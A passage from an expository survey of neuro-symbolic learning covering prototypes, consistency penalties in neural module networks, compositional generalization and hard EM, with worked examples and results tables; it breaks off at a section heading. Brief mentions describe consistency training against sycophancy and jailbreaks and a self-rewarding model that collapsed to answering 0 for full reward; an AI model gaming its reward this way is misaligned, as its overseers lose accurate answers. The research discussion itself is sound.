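Training combines the labelled examples with the usual requirement that the concepts lead to the right final label. In an ordinary network, training can push the prediction for an unlabelled image of a 3 towards any digit that makes the sum correct. With prototypes, the size of each correction also depends on how closely the image already resembles the concept, so an image that looks like the labelled 3 is less likely to be classified as an 8.

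Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sums. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, which allowed 49 different shortcuts. They added prototypes to several neuro-symbolic systems, including DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network for outputs that break the rules. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits:

| System | Labels for sums only | Pretrained on the labelled images | With prototypes |
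|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The systems in the middle column started from the same labelled images, with many altered copies added, and still did much worse. The effect of a few labels at the start of training is easily lost later, whereas prototypes influence every prediction. Repeating the pretraining before each epoch was more competitive and gave Semantic Loss a score of 0.94. On a second task, with coloured shapes, ordinary pretraining brought DeepProbLog to 0.91, close to the 0.94 with prototypes.

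The method may be less stable than these results suggest. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) reran the Semantic Loss version on the digit task and got an average digit accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 98% in the original paper. The standard deviation over ten runs was 17 percentage points, because some runs still learned shortcuts.

Soft-PNet uses a list of the concept combinations that fit each label. For the sum 10, the list runs from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. Soft-PNet scores each pair by how well the two images match the prototypes, then trains the network towards a weighted mixture of the best candidates. It reached 96.4% on the digits, while a similar search without prototypes reached 26.6%.

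Galván-López and colleagues conclude that the labelled examples (prototypes) are the most important component. Their test on small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits only partly supports this. Removing the prototypes lowered digit accuracy from 98.6% to 90.0%, but keeping them and considering only one candidate solution at a time lowered it to 73.0%.

None of these experiments used a neural module network, which would also have to learn some of its operations. A find module for photographs would also need examples for a very large number of nouns, and missing examples hurt performance. In the task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

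Real pictures were harder as well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used prototypes on a driving dataset with 21 concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians, and 126 labelled images. Concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and accuracy on the driving actions fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Some concepts were rare, and the labels followed an unusual convention. Annotators marked pedestrians only when they were the reason for the car to stop, so if pedestrians were crossing but a red light had already stopped the car, the correct label was "no pedestrian".

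## Can related questions correct a module without labels for its output?

Labelled boxes, number labels and prototypes all specify what some of a network's intermediate outputs should be. In their 2021 work on paired examples, Gupta and colleagues instead tried comparing outputs across related questions. If two questions about the same passage share a step, such as `find[field goal]`, that step should return the same words both times. Training can penalize any difference between the two outputs, even without labels for the correct words.

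### A penalty for different outputs

The two outputs can differ because find receives contextualized representations. In "Who kicked the longest field goal?", the vector for "field goal" may also encode "longest", and the passage's word vectors depend on the question too.

Let p and q be the probabilities that find gives to the passage's words for the two questions. The penalty is the symmetric KL divergence:

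penalty = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the penalty adds the values for both orders.

Suppose a passage mentions three field goals. For a question about the longest one, find assigns a probability of 0.9 to that goal and 0.05 to each of the others. For "How many field goals were scored?", it assigns 1/3 to each goal. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.70 + 0.93, or about 1.64. The penalty falls to zero if find assigns the same probabilities for both questions, whether they are split evenly or put 0.9 on the longest goal.

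Gupta and colleagues added this penalty to the usual losses for the program and the answer and the loss that keeps numbers near their events. They left out their earlier automatic labels for numbers and dates, so no module had labels for its output. The penalty lets the find module use context to interpret a word, which hiding the rest of the sentence would prevent. It discourages only uses of context that change the module's output between paired questions.

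### A question without an answer

In their main example, several questions about a football game share the step of finding the field goals:

| Question | Program |
|---|---|
| Who kicked the longest field goal? | `relocate(find-max-num(find[field goal]))` |
| How long was the shortest field goal? | `find-num(find-min-num(find[field goal]))` |
| How many field goals were scored? | `count(find[field goals])` |
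| What were the field goals? | `span(find[field goals])` |

Without the penalty, Gupta and colleagues found that `find` returned only the longest goal for the first question and only the shortest for the second. Both answers can still be right, because the maximum or minimum of a single number is that number. But `find` then learns little from these questions that helps with the third, which needs all the goals.

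The researchers constructed the fourth question themselves and paired each of the others with it. Nobody supplied its answer or the correct output of `find`. It contains neither "longest" nor "shortest", so it gives `find` no hint about which single goal to return. The `find` output for each of the other questions has to match the output for this one, so all the outputs have to match each other.

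If the goals were 25, 38 and 45 yards long, `find` could return seven non-empty sets of them. Four include the 45-yard goal, as the first question requires. Two of those four also include the 25-yard goal, as the second requires. Only one of these two has three members, the correct count. The answers to the original questions therefore determine the right output, and the constructed question links them.

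### Three sources of pairs

The training set had 18,299 questions, and Gupta and colleagues obtained pairs for them in three ways.

They first searched the dataset for questions about the same passage whose programs both contain a `find` step with equivalent wording. For example, one question asks for the term used for the Yorkist defeat at Ludford Bridge, and another asks whether that defeat came before a period of pillaging. They compared the wording with BERTScore, which measures how similar two phrases are by comparing their word vectors. They accepted a match if the score was above 0.6 and both phrases mentioned the same people or places. The second condition separates Jay Feely's field goal from Janikowski's, because BERTScore rates the two phrases as very similar. The search produced 7,018 pairings for 6,039 questions.

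Templates provided partners for 10,882 questions. One template puts "What were the" in front of the event, as in the field-goal example. Another turns a question about the largest of something into one about the smallest. A third splits a comparison of two dates into two questions. This produces ungrammatical questions such as "When did the Battle of Rullion Green?", but the grammar matters little because nobody has to answer them.

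The third source was BART, a language model that they trained to generate a question for a given answer. They gave it random numbers and dates from passages and kept 2,632 of the generated questions, which they paired with 2,079 questions from the dataset. They excluded football passages because BART tended to generate questions like "How many yards was the TD pass?" when the game had several touchdown passes.

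### Better answers and better modules

Each source raised answer F1 on the test questions, and the combination raised it most:

| Training | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| No pairs | 70.3 |
| Pairs found in the data | 71.0 |
| Generated pairs | 71.2 |
| Template pairs | 72.3 |
| All pairs | 73.5 |
| MTMSN (conventional model) | 72.8 |

The overall gain of 3.2 points is statistically significant. The smaller differences are less certain, because the researchers trained each model only twice and kept the version that did better on the validation questions.

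The effect on the modules was much larger. In this table, lower scores are better:

| Modules | No pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.3 | 13.0 |
| `find` | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| `filter` | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| `find-num` and `find-date` | 30.6 | 8.3 |
| `relocate` | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| `find-max-num` and `find-min-num` | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The penalty applied only to `find`, but `filter` and the number and date modules also improved, probably because they received better input. Only `relocate` got slightly worse.

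Both overall scores are higher than any of the module scores below them, so they are probably not comparable with the 11.2 that Subramanian and colleagues reported for their basic text network. If the scores for `find` alone are comparable, pairing improved `find` more than the number and date labels did, since those labels brought its score to 7.6. But the models in the two studies were trained on different sets of questions.

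### Consistent but wrong

Gupta and colleagues then tested which pairs were necessary. They used only questions that ask for a maximum, a minimum or a count, and paired them with constructed questions such as "What were the field goals?"

| Questions with pairs | Overall F1 | Max and min F1 | Count F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Max and min | 60.9 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
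| Max and count | 60.8 | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| Max, min and count | 71.1 | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairing only the maximum and count questions hardly improved faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues explain that the network could satisfy the penalty by returning the longest goal for both the original question and the constructed one, which made the two outputs consistent but both wrong.

The count questions did not prevent this, even though marking a single goal gives a count of 1. A count provides little information about which words `find` should mark, and the network still got many counts wrong, with a count F1 of 43.0. Adding pairs for the minimum questions made the shortcut much harder to maintain. The constructed question is worded the same whether its partner asks for the longest or shortest goal, so returning the longest no longer works for both.

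The maximum and minimum pairs weren't enough either. A `find` module that returned only the longest and shortest goals would work for both kinds of question while leaving out every goal in between. This may be why count F1 stayed at 39.7 without the count pairs but reached 58.8 with all three kinds of pairs.

Similarly, a second task removes a reasoning shortcut only if the shortcut's wrong concepts conflict with that task's rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that when several tasks share concepts, those concepts must satisfy the rules of all the tasks at once. This result assumes that the network fits every task perfectly, and the network with maximum and count pairs was far from doing so.

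Consistency has the same weakness when used as a diagnostic test. Marconato and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same task and comparing the concepts they learn. If the networks all predict labels accurately but disagree about concepts, at least some have learned a shortcut, though agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because they may all have learned the same one.

### What the method requires

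The method needs gold programs during training, because the programs show which steps two questions share. Gupta and colleagues used only questions that had programs, which came from simple rules and crowd workers. At test time, the network used its own parser.

The method also depends on the rule for deciding that two phrases mean the same thing. If the rule matched "field goals" with "field goals in the second quarter", the penalty would push `find` towards the same output for both, even though the correct outputs differ. The researchers don't report how often their matching was wrong.

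The dataset contained 23,215 questions, about a quarter of DROP, and the available modules could express all of these questions. The results therefore don't show whether pairing would help on the rest of DROP, where missing operations can also distort the modules.

### Consistent programs

*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) shows how much comparing related examples depends on whether their correct steps really are the same. It compares programs instead of module outputs. Its parser translates sentences about computer-drawn shapes into programs and learns only from whether each sentence is true. The programs' operations are fixed and always run correctly, but many wrong programs return the right truth value by coincidence.

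The researchers made 1,579 pairs of sentences that shared a phrase, such as "yellow object above a black object". They rewarded the parser for translating the phrase into the same operations in both sentences. On the public test set, the percentage of sentences that the parser judged correctly for all four of their pictures rose from 69.6% to 71.0%.

Changing the programming language had a larger effect, raising that share from 61.3% to 69.6% before the reward was added. In the old language, "There is a tower" needed different operations depending on how the sentence continued, so rewarding consistency could have favoured wrong programs over correct ones.

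### Later uses of consistency

*Naturally Supervised 3D Visual Grounding with Language-Regularized Concept Learners* (Feng, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied consistency rules within a single program. Its system, LARC, finds objects in 3D scans of rooms from descriptions such as "the chair beside the shelf". LARC's relation modules return a probability for every pair of objects. A language model listed which relations are symmetric, such as "near", and which can't hold in both directions, such as "above". Training penalized outputs that broke these rules. Training also replaced words with synonyms, such as "wardrobe" with "dresser", and required the same final answer.

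These rules, together with a penalty that suppressed weak relations, raised accuracy from 27.6% to 36.6% without object labels. Training the original system on object labels instead gave 31.6%, though the labels were attached to imperfect object detections. Feng and colleagues show examples of more symmetric outputs but don't score the modules' outputs against correct ones. Symmetry alone could not establish that the outputs were correct, because "near" and "far" are both symmetric and a network that swapped them would still obey the rule.

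Researchers have also applied consistency to the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to have similar activations for a plain prompt and for the same prompt inside misleading text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends this to attention weights, compared using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. This is close to the penalty on `find`, but activations have no names that indicate what they should contain. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the activation method as keeping the plain prompt's activations fixed and changing only those for the misleading version. Any error in the response to the plain prompt therefore becomes part of the target.

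Other methods compare only final answers. In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a model pairs of linked questions about a picture, such as whether a batter has hit the ball and which way the ball is flying. Rewarding only consistent answers raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 33.2% to 61.7%. But their measure counts two wrong answers as consistent, so another model they compared scored 62.1% on consistency with both answers right in only 4.4% of pairs.

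The same problem can become extreme when a language model learns from its own majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and training rewards the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the model converges on the answer it favoured at the start, whether or not that answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model learned to answer 0 regardless of the problem. For one chemistry problem, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still 0, which received full reward because all its attempts gave that answer.

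One response is to look at the intermediate steps as well. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* introduces CoVo, which measures how consistently a solution's steps support its final answer and how long other answers remain plausible. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this reportedly makes training more stable. Another option is to encourage the model to try different answers, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that this can't correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the model's attempts, but something else has to identify it.

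## Do networks with faithful modules generalize better?

Faithful modules should help a network handle new combinations of familiar operations, an ability that researchers call systematic or compositional generalization. Suppose training never includes a program with two filter modules, such as `count(filter[small](filter[black](find[dogs])))`. If `find` returns all the dogs and each `filter` removes exactly the boxes that lack its property, the program should still give the right answer. If `find` does some of the filtering, the other modules may have adapted to this during training and may fail in a new program.

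Berlot-Attwell applies this reasoning in reverse, arguing that if a network fails on new programs even when given the gold programs, there is reason to doubt that its modules are faithful. But the argument is strictly valid only for perfect modules. It doesn't show that a network with fairly good modules will do better than one with bad modules, or that a network that generalizes must have faithful ones. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still describes the idea that reusable components help with unfamiliar combinations as a hypothesis, with some encouraging results in structured settings.

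*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks learned a function of two inputs on two quarters of a circle and then had to extend it to the other two quarters. A network with separate processing channels learned the component functions and generalized well, while two less modular networks did much worse outside the training region.

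### Opposite results on photographs and text

Subramanian and colleagues tested the expectation on both of their datasets. For NLVR2, they divided the examples in three ways:

| Test | Programs in training | Programs in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | length of at most 7 | length above 7 |
| More filters | at most one filter | at least two filters |
| New combination | never both filter and with-relation | both filter and with-relation |

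On ordinary NLVR2 data, the Layer-count network had a faithfulness F1 score of 0.11, the Sum-count network had 0.28, and the Graph-count network with hidden words and pretraining had 0.47. The more faithful networks did not generalize better, and Layer-count, the least faithful, tended to do best.

The researchers give no figures for these tests, so the size of Layer-count's advantage is unknown. Layer-count was also 2.5 points more accurate than the most faithful network on ordinary NLVR2 data, so it could have come first on the new programs even if all three networks lost the same amount of accuracy.

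The result on DROP was the opposite. Subramanian and colleagues trained a text network on questions that need a maximum or a greater-than comparison, then tested it on questions that need a minimum or a less-than comparison. They supplied gold programs throughout. The network scored 32.3 F1 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

An invented example shows why the labels could matter so much here. A passage reports field goals of 25, 38 and 45 yards. One `find` module spreads its weight evenly over the three, and another puts 0.9 on the longest and 0.05 on each of the others. Suppose `find-num` passes these weights on to the right numbers, and the maximum and minimum modules use three random draws, as in Gupta and colleagues' formula. The probabilities of a correct answer are then:

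| Output of `find` | Longest: 45 yards | Shortest: 25 yards |
|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 on the longest goal | 0.999 | 0.14 |

When the training questions ask only for the maximum, a `find-num` module that selects only the longest goal has a lower loss (0.001) than one that returns all three lengths (0.35), so training favours the wrong behaviour. When a question then asks for the shortest goal, the network with that module answers 45 yards with a probability of 0.73. Labels that require `find-num` to return all three lengths remove this shortcut.

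### Held-out question types

Gupta and colleagues' pairing method trains `find` to give the same output for related questions. They tested it on two types of program that they left out of training. The first, complex arithmetic, adds or subtracts the results of longer calculations, such as finding the difference between the highest and lowest arsenic levels linked to skin cancer. The second, filter-argmax, filters events before choosing the largest or smallest, as in "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?"

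The table gives F1 scores. "Familiar" refers to validation questions with program types that the network had met in training.

| Model | Arithmetic: familiar | Arithmetic: new | New, gold programs | Filter-argmax: familiar | Filter-argmax: new | New, gold programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN (conventional) | 67.3 | 44.1 | – | 67.5 | 59.3 | – |
| Module network | 64.3 | 29.5 | 42.1 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
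| Module network with pairs | 67.2 | 47.2 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 |

Pairing helped far more on new program types than on familiar ones. For filter-argmax, it added 0.5 points on familiar questions and 6.7 on new ones. With gold programs, the gains were 12.6 and 11.8 points. These must come from better execution, because the parser isn't used.

Gupta and colleagues warn that the test sets are "quite small". The module network's lead over MTMSN is not statistically significant when it uses its own parser (p = 0.5). The lead is significant with gold programs (p = 0.05), but MTMSN gets no comparable help. They report no significance test for the comparison that matters most here, between the module networks with and without pairs. They also measured faithfulness on networks trained on all the program types, so the link between faithfulness and these gains is indirect.

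### How the modules are connected

A network's generalization also depends on how its modules are connected (its layout) and which words control each module (its parametrization). Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) studied both in *Systematic Generalization* using SQOOP, a dataset of small pictures that each contain five letters or digits. Each question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

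In the hardest version, each object on the left-hand side of a question is paired with only one object on the right. If A is paired with K, the training questions include "Is A left of K?" but never "Is A left of B?" The network trains on a million examples of 144 questions and must then answer the other 4,896. It could learn that a question about A always concerns K and ignore the second word.

Each module network has three modules of the same general design, one for each of the two object words and one for the relation. In the tree layout, the two object-word modules process the picture separately, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next.

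The tree network answered nearly all the new questions correctly, but the chain network did barely better than chance. Both could answer the questions when training included all of them. Among conventional networks, MAC got 13.7% of the new questions wrong and FiLM, which uses the question to rescale picture features, got 34.7% wrong. A suitable modular structure can therefore help a lot, but dividing a network into modules isn't enough by itself.

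Bahdanau and colleagues then let the network learn the layout by adjusting the probability of using a tree instead of a chain. On the hardest version, the result depended strongly on the starting probability:

| Starting probability of a tree | Module design | Final probability of a tree | Errors on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Residual | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | Residual | 0.56 | 1.6% |
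| 0.9 | Residual | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | Find | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | Find | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | Find | 1.00 | 0.4% |

A Residual module has its own weights for each word, whereas Find modules share most of theirs. In the second row, the network answers well without having settled on a structure. When the researchers evaluated the two layouts separately, the tree was about 99% accurate and the chain about 60%. If the tree has a weight of 0.56 and puts all its probability on the right answer, that answer wins even when the chain puts all its probability on the wrong one. Low error rates on new questions therefore don't guarantee that a network has settled on the right program.

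In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree layout and let each module learn which words to use. The average error rate was 27.2% with one partner per object, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with eighteen. They measured how clearly the two lower modules divided the object words X and Y between them:

κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over k in {1, 2} of αₖ,w / (1 − αₖ,R)

Here αₖ,w is the weight module k gives to word w, and R is the relation word. Suppose module 1 gives weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to X, Y and R, and module 2 gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If we leave out R, module 1 gives X 0.86 of its remaining weight and module 2 gives Y 0.71, so κ is 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfect division.

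When the training questions paired each object with only one other, networks with a high κ generalized much better. With two partners per object, many networks generalized well with a κ of only about 0.6, so the link between κ and generalization weakened as the training questions became more varied. These results don't directly test whether faithful modules generalize better, because κ measures which words control a module, not whether its output marks the right object.

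### How much each module should handle

D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, asked how finely to divide a network's work among modules. A network can use one module for all operations, one for each group of operations, such as those involving colours or shapes, or one for each operation, such as detecting red. They varied this division in the encoder that first processes the picture, the modules in the program, and the classifier that gives the answer. All their networks received gold programs.

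VQA-MNIST is a set of yes-or-no tasks about handwritten digits that vary in identity, colour, size and brightness. These properties allow 450 combinations, and the networks trained on only some of them. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, networks with a separate encoder for each group of operations did best, and the gaps between designs reached about 15 percentage points. In the two tasks tested with ten times as many examples of the same combinations, the extra data did not help.

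They also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that each object appeared with only one other object in training. A network with one shared Find module scored 84%, and one with separate Residual modules scored 88.5%. With the usual five objects, both had scored above 99%.

Grouped encoders raised Vector-NMN's accuracy from 73.2% to 77.3% on the new colour-shape combinations in CoGenT, the CLEVR variant that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders. Accuracy on questions about an object's shape rose from 40% to 52%. But overall accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 98.0% to 94.4%, and the grouped version did worse on CLOSURE's new programs.

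Of these tests, only CLOSURE changed the programs, while the others changed which properties or objects appeared together. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more modules allow more networks, so when training covers few program layouts, the networks assembled for new programs may differ more from the trained ones. They didn't score module outputs, so we don't know whether faithfulness changed along with accuracy.

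### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that the "faithful" image network was only partly faithful. Its F1 was 0.47, against a ceiling of 0.89, and errors accumulate in longer programs. If each learned step were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, two steps would both be right 64% of the time, and four steps would all be right 41% of the time. Layer-count can avoid some of these errors because it can count from visual features that already carry information about the whole sentence. A network that relies less on its program may also be less affected when the program changes.

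Even modules that select the right objects may produce a wrong answer when a new program combines them. In an invented example, a photograph shows two small black dogs, and `find` and each `filter` score both of them at 0.9. With one filter, each dog's probability is 0.81, and Sum-count adds these to get 1.62, which is closest to the correct count of 2. With two filters, each probability is 0.73 and the total is 1.46, which is closest to 1. The faithfulness metric would count both dogs as found in both cases, because their probabilities are above 0.5. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) makes the general point that learning the right modules does not guarantee generalization, because a new problem can combine known modules in new ways.

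The tests also differ in whether they use the modules that the researchers improved. The most faithful image network improved over Layer-count mainly in `find`. F1 rose less for `filter`, from 0.20 to 0.41, and only from 0.37 to 0.47 for `with-relation`. Two of the NLVR2 tests require new uses of `filter` or `with-relation`. On DROP, the labels corrected `find-num` directly and `find` indirectly, and the minimum questions depend on these modules.

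Whether a shortcut causes errors also depends on the new programs. Suppose `find` has taken over filtering, so `find[dogs]` returns only black dogs. The program `filter[small](filter[black](find[dogs]))` still gives the right result, because it selects black dogs anyway. Adding more filters therefore may not reveal the shortcut, whereas asking for the shortest field goal reveals a `find` module that returns only the longest.

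*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference with small language models that apply sequences of functions to strings. Sorting letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting, so a new sequence may be equivalent to one the model saw in training. Models trained only on final outputs scored about 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and about 70% when all of them did.

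Models also trained on the intermediate outputs did nearly perfectly on random splits, even when the new sequences had no equivalents in training. But models with and without this training did worse when functions appeared in positions that were rare in training. Pruthi and colleagues studied simple sequences, not trees of modules, but their results suggest that even good intermediate steps may not carry over to longer programs.

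### Does the content of the labels matter?

The gain on DROP might also come from the extra training signal, whether or not it makes the modules faithful. Studies of language models that write out their steps have tested this by training some models on steps copied from unrelated problems.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial school mathematics problems. On problems harder than any in training, models scored 58.0% after training with correct steps, 17.4% with steps from other problems and 17.7% with no steps. The content of the steps clearly mattered, but it didn't have to be perfect. Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences in each solution left accuracy at 60.1%, even though none of the resulting solutions was valid.

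Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found the opposite with mazes. On one unfamiliar type of maze, a model trained on steps from unrelated mazes solved 95.4%, while a model trained on correct steps solved 62.1%. Training on intermediate steps can therefore improve generalization even when the steps are irrelevant to the problem.

This seems less likely in a module network, where later modules compute the answer from the earlier outputs. If `find-num` learns to return the wrong numbers, a fixed formula for the minimum can't recover the right number. Gupta and colleagues' pairing experiments also suggest faithfulness matters, because answers to count questions improved most with the set of pairs that made the modules most faithful. But that set also had more pairs, and the tests used familiar program types.

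A direct test would be to train the same DROP network on the same maximum questions with correct number labels, labels swapped between questions, or no labels. Researchers would then score its answers and module outputs on the minimum questions. If swapped labels helped as much as correct ones, faithfulness could not explain the gain. Researchers could also test the network trained without labels after replacing the output of `find` with the correct spans. If its score then rose from 32.3 towards 78.3, the fault would lie in `find`.

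For NLVR2, the same approach would mean training both Layer-count and Graph-count with correct box labels, swapped labels and no labels, while processing the sentence the same way each time. The published comparison changed the counting module, the visible words and the pretraining together, so it can't separate their effects. Some of the new programs should use `find` without the filter it has absorbed, since faithful and collapsed modules should give different answers on those programs.

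## How does hard EM choose among many equations that give the right number?

The hidden steps in a module network are probabilities over boxes or words, and nobody could list all the probabilities that lead to the right answer. Numerical reading comprehension has a simpler version of this problem when the model answers by writing a short equation. Fixed code does the arithmetic, so the only hidden step is the choice of numbers and operations, and a computer can list every short equation that gives the known answer.

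Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, developed a training method for questions where several equations give the right number. One of their examples is a DROP question that asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. Bironas kicked field goals of 37, 37, 40 and 25 yards, and Carney kicked one of 36, so the correct equation is 40 − 36 = 4. The passage also mentions touchdown passes of 41 and 10 yards and a season record of 8–6, so 41 − 37 and 10 − 6 also give 4. These two solutions are spurious because they don't compare the field goals the question asks about.

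### Listing the equations

A solution is one particular derivation of an answer, which here means an equation. The solution set Z contains every solution z in a defined search space that gives the known answer y:

Z = {z : f(z) = y}

where f(z) is the result of the equation.

There are infinitely many equations, so Min and colleagues limited the search for DROP to equations with two numbers and one operation. The numbers can come from the passage, the question or a list of ten special numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 12, 100 and 1,000). With 100 on the list, a model can calculate, for example, what percentage of people do not belong to a group.

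The paper's shortened version of the football passage contains ten numbers. They form 45 pairs, and each pair allows one sum and two differences, which makes 135 equations. Four of these give 4: 40 − 36, 10 − 6, and two versions of 41 − 37, since there were two 37-yard field goals. The special numbers add more equations that give 4, such as 7 − 3.

The solution sets for the 46,973 training questions with numeric answers contain a median of 3 solutions and an average of 8.2, because some questions have a great many. Min and colleagues report that their search space covers 93% of the development questions.

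Hard EM also assumes that each set of candidate equations contains one correct solution, which isn't always true. If a question asks how many field goals there were and the model has no counting operation, every equation that gives the right number is spurious.

Building the set requires the answer, so the set exists only during training. At test time, the model has to choose from the whole search space, including the equations that give wrong numbers.

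### Three ways to train on the list

Let P(z) be the probability that the model gives to solution z for a particular question and passage. The simplest method treats the first solution, z₁, as correct and ignores the others:

loss = −log P(z₁)

This works fairly well when the solutions are stretches of text. Min and colleagues think this is because answers tend to appear early in a paragraph.

Maximum marginal likelihood (MML), which Gupta and colleagues used to train their parser, raises the total probability of all the solutions in the set:

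loss = −log Σ P(z)

Hard EM replaces the sum with a maximum:

loss = −log max P(z)

At each update, the model computes the probability of every solution in the set. Training then raises the probability of the most likely one, as if an annotator had marked it correct. When the question comes up again, the model recomputes the probabilities, so a different solution may be the most likely.

Expectation–maximization (EM) is a method for fitting models with hidden variables. It alternates between estimating the hidden values and updating the model. Ordinary EM assigns probabilities to all possible hidden values, while hard EM keeps only the most probable one. *Truncated Variational Expectation Maximization* (2016) describes hard EM as a heuristic that assumes one can find the most probable value.

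With about eight equations per question, finding the one the model considers most likely is easy. Other applications of hard EM need an approximate search. CANTOR, the model in *Chaining Simultaneous Thoughts for Numerical Reasoning* (2022), also learns with hard EM, but its hidden choice is which positions in the network should hold an equation's operations. Its training uses beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each stage.

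Min and colleagues have two objections to MML. First, any subset of the solutions can make their total probability large, even if every solution in that subset is spurious. Second, training maximizes this total, but at test time the model outputs its single most probable equation. Suppose three solutions have a probability of 0.15 each and an equation with the wrong result has 0.20. The solutions add up to 0.45, but the model outputs the wrong equation.

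Hard EM trains the model to give one solution a high probability, which removes the second problem but doesn't fully remove the first. If the model puts all its probability on 41 − 37, the MML and hard EM losses are both zero. Neither loss depends on which solution is correct, so any advantage of hard EM has to come from how training proceeds.

### What one update does

Training changes the model's parameters according to the gradient of the loss, written ∇. Let S be the total probability of the solution set. Because ∇P(z) = P(z) ∇log P(z), the gradient of the MML loss is

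∇(−log S) = −Σ [P(z) / S] ∇log P(z)

MML therefore trains on every solution at once and weights each by P(z)/S, its share of the set's probability. For hard EM, the gradient is

−∇log P(z\*)

where z\* is the most probable solution in the set. That solution gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0.

Suppose that early in training the model gives 41 − 37 a probability of 0.05, 40 − 36 a probability of 0.04 and 10 − 6 a probability of 0.01. For simplicity, the two versions of 41 − 37 count as one. These probabilities sum to 0.10, so the MML weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

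To see the effect of these weights, imagine a model that stores a separate score for each equation and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. One training step of size 1 then changes each score by its weight minus its probability. If another 90 equations give wrong numbers and have a probability of 0.01 each, the results are:

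| Equation | Probability before | Change in score, MML | Probability after, MML | Change in score, hard EM | Probability after, hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 − 37 (spurious) | 0.050 | +0.45 | 0.076 | +0.95 | 0.121 |
| 40 − 36 (correct) | 0.040 | +0.36 | 0.055 | −0.04 | 0.036 |
| 10 − 6 (spurious) | 0.010 | +0.09 | 0.011 | −0.01 | 0.009 |
| All 90 wrong answers | 0.900 | −0.01 each | 0.859 | −0.01 each | 0.834 |

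The hard EM step reinforced the wrong equation, 41 − 37, and made the correct one, 40 − 36, less probable. The wrong equation was 1.25 times as probable as the correct one before the step and about 3.4 times as probable after it. With MML, the ratio rises only to about 1.4. An early lead therefore grows under both methods, but much faster under hard EM.

The BERT-based model that Min and colleagues trained labels every number as added, subtracted, multiplied by 0.01 or unused. It multiplies the probabilities of these labels to score an equation, instead of learning a separate score for each one. The correct equation, 40 − 36, requires the model to label 40 as added, 36 as subtracted and everything else as unused. Training on 41 − 37 makes the model more likely to label 40 and 36 as unused, which directly lowers the probability of the correct equation.

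This design also lowers the probability of the right number when the model splits its probability between equations. Suppose the model gives 40 and 41 each a 50% chance of being added, gives 36 and one 37 each a 50% chance of being subtracted, and gives the other numbers no chance of being used. Then 40 − 36 and 41 − 37 each have a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The other 7/8 of the probability goes to combinations that give wrong numbers, such as 41 − 36.

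In the earlier example, MML would push the chance of adding 41 towards 0.5 and the chance of adding 40 towards 0.4, whereas hard EM would push them towards 1 and 0. One reason hard EM works better with such a model may be that it avoids training on a mixture of equations that the model can't represent well.

### How the correct equation can overtake

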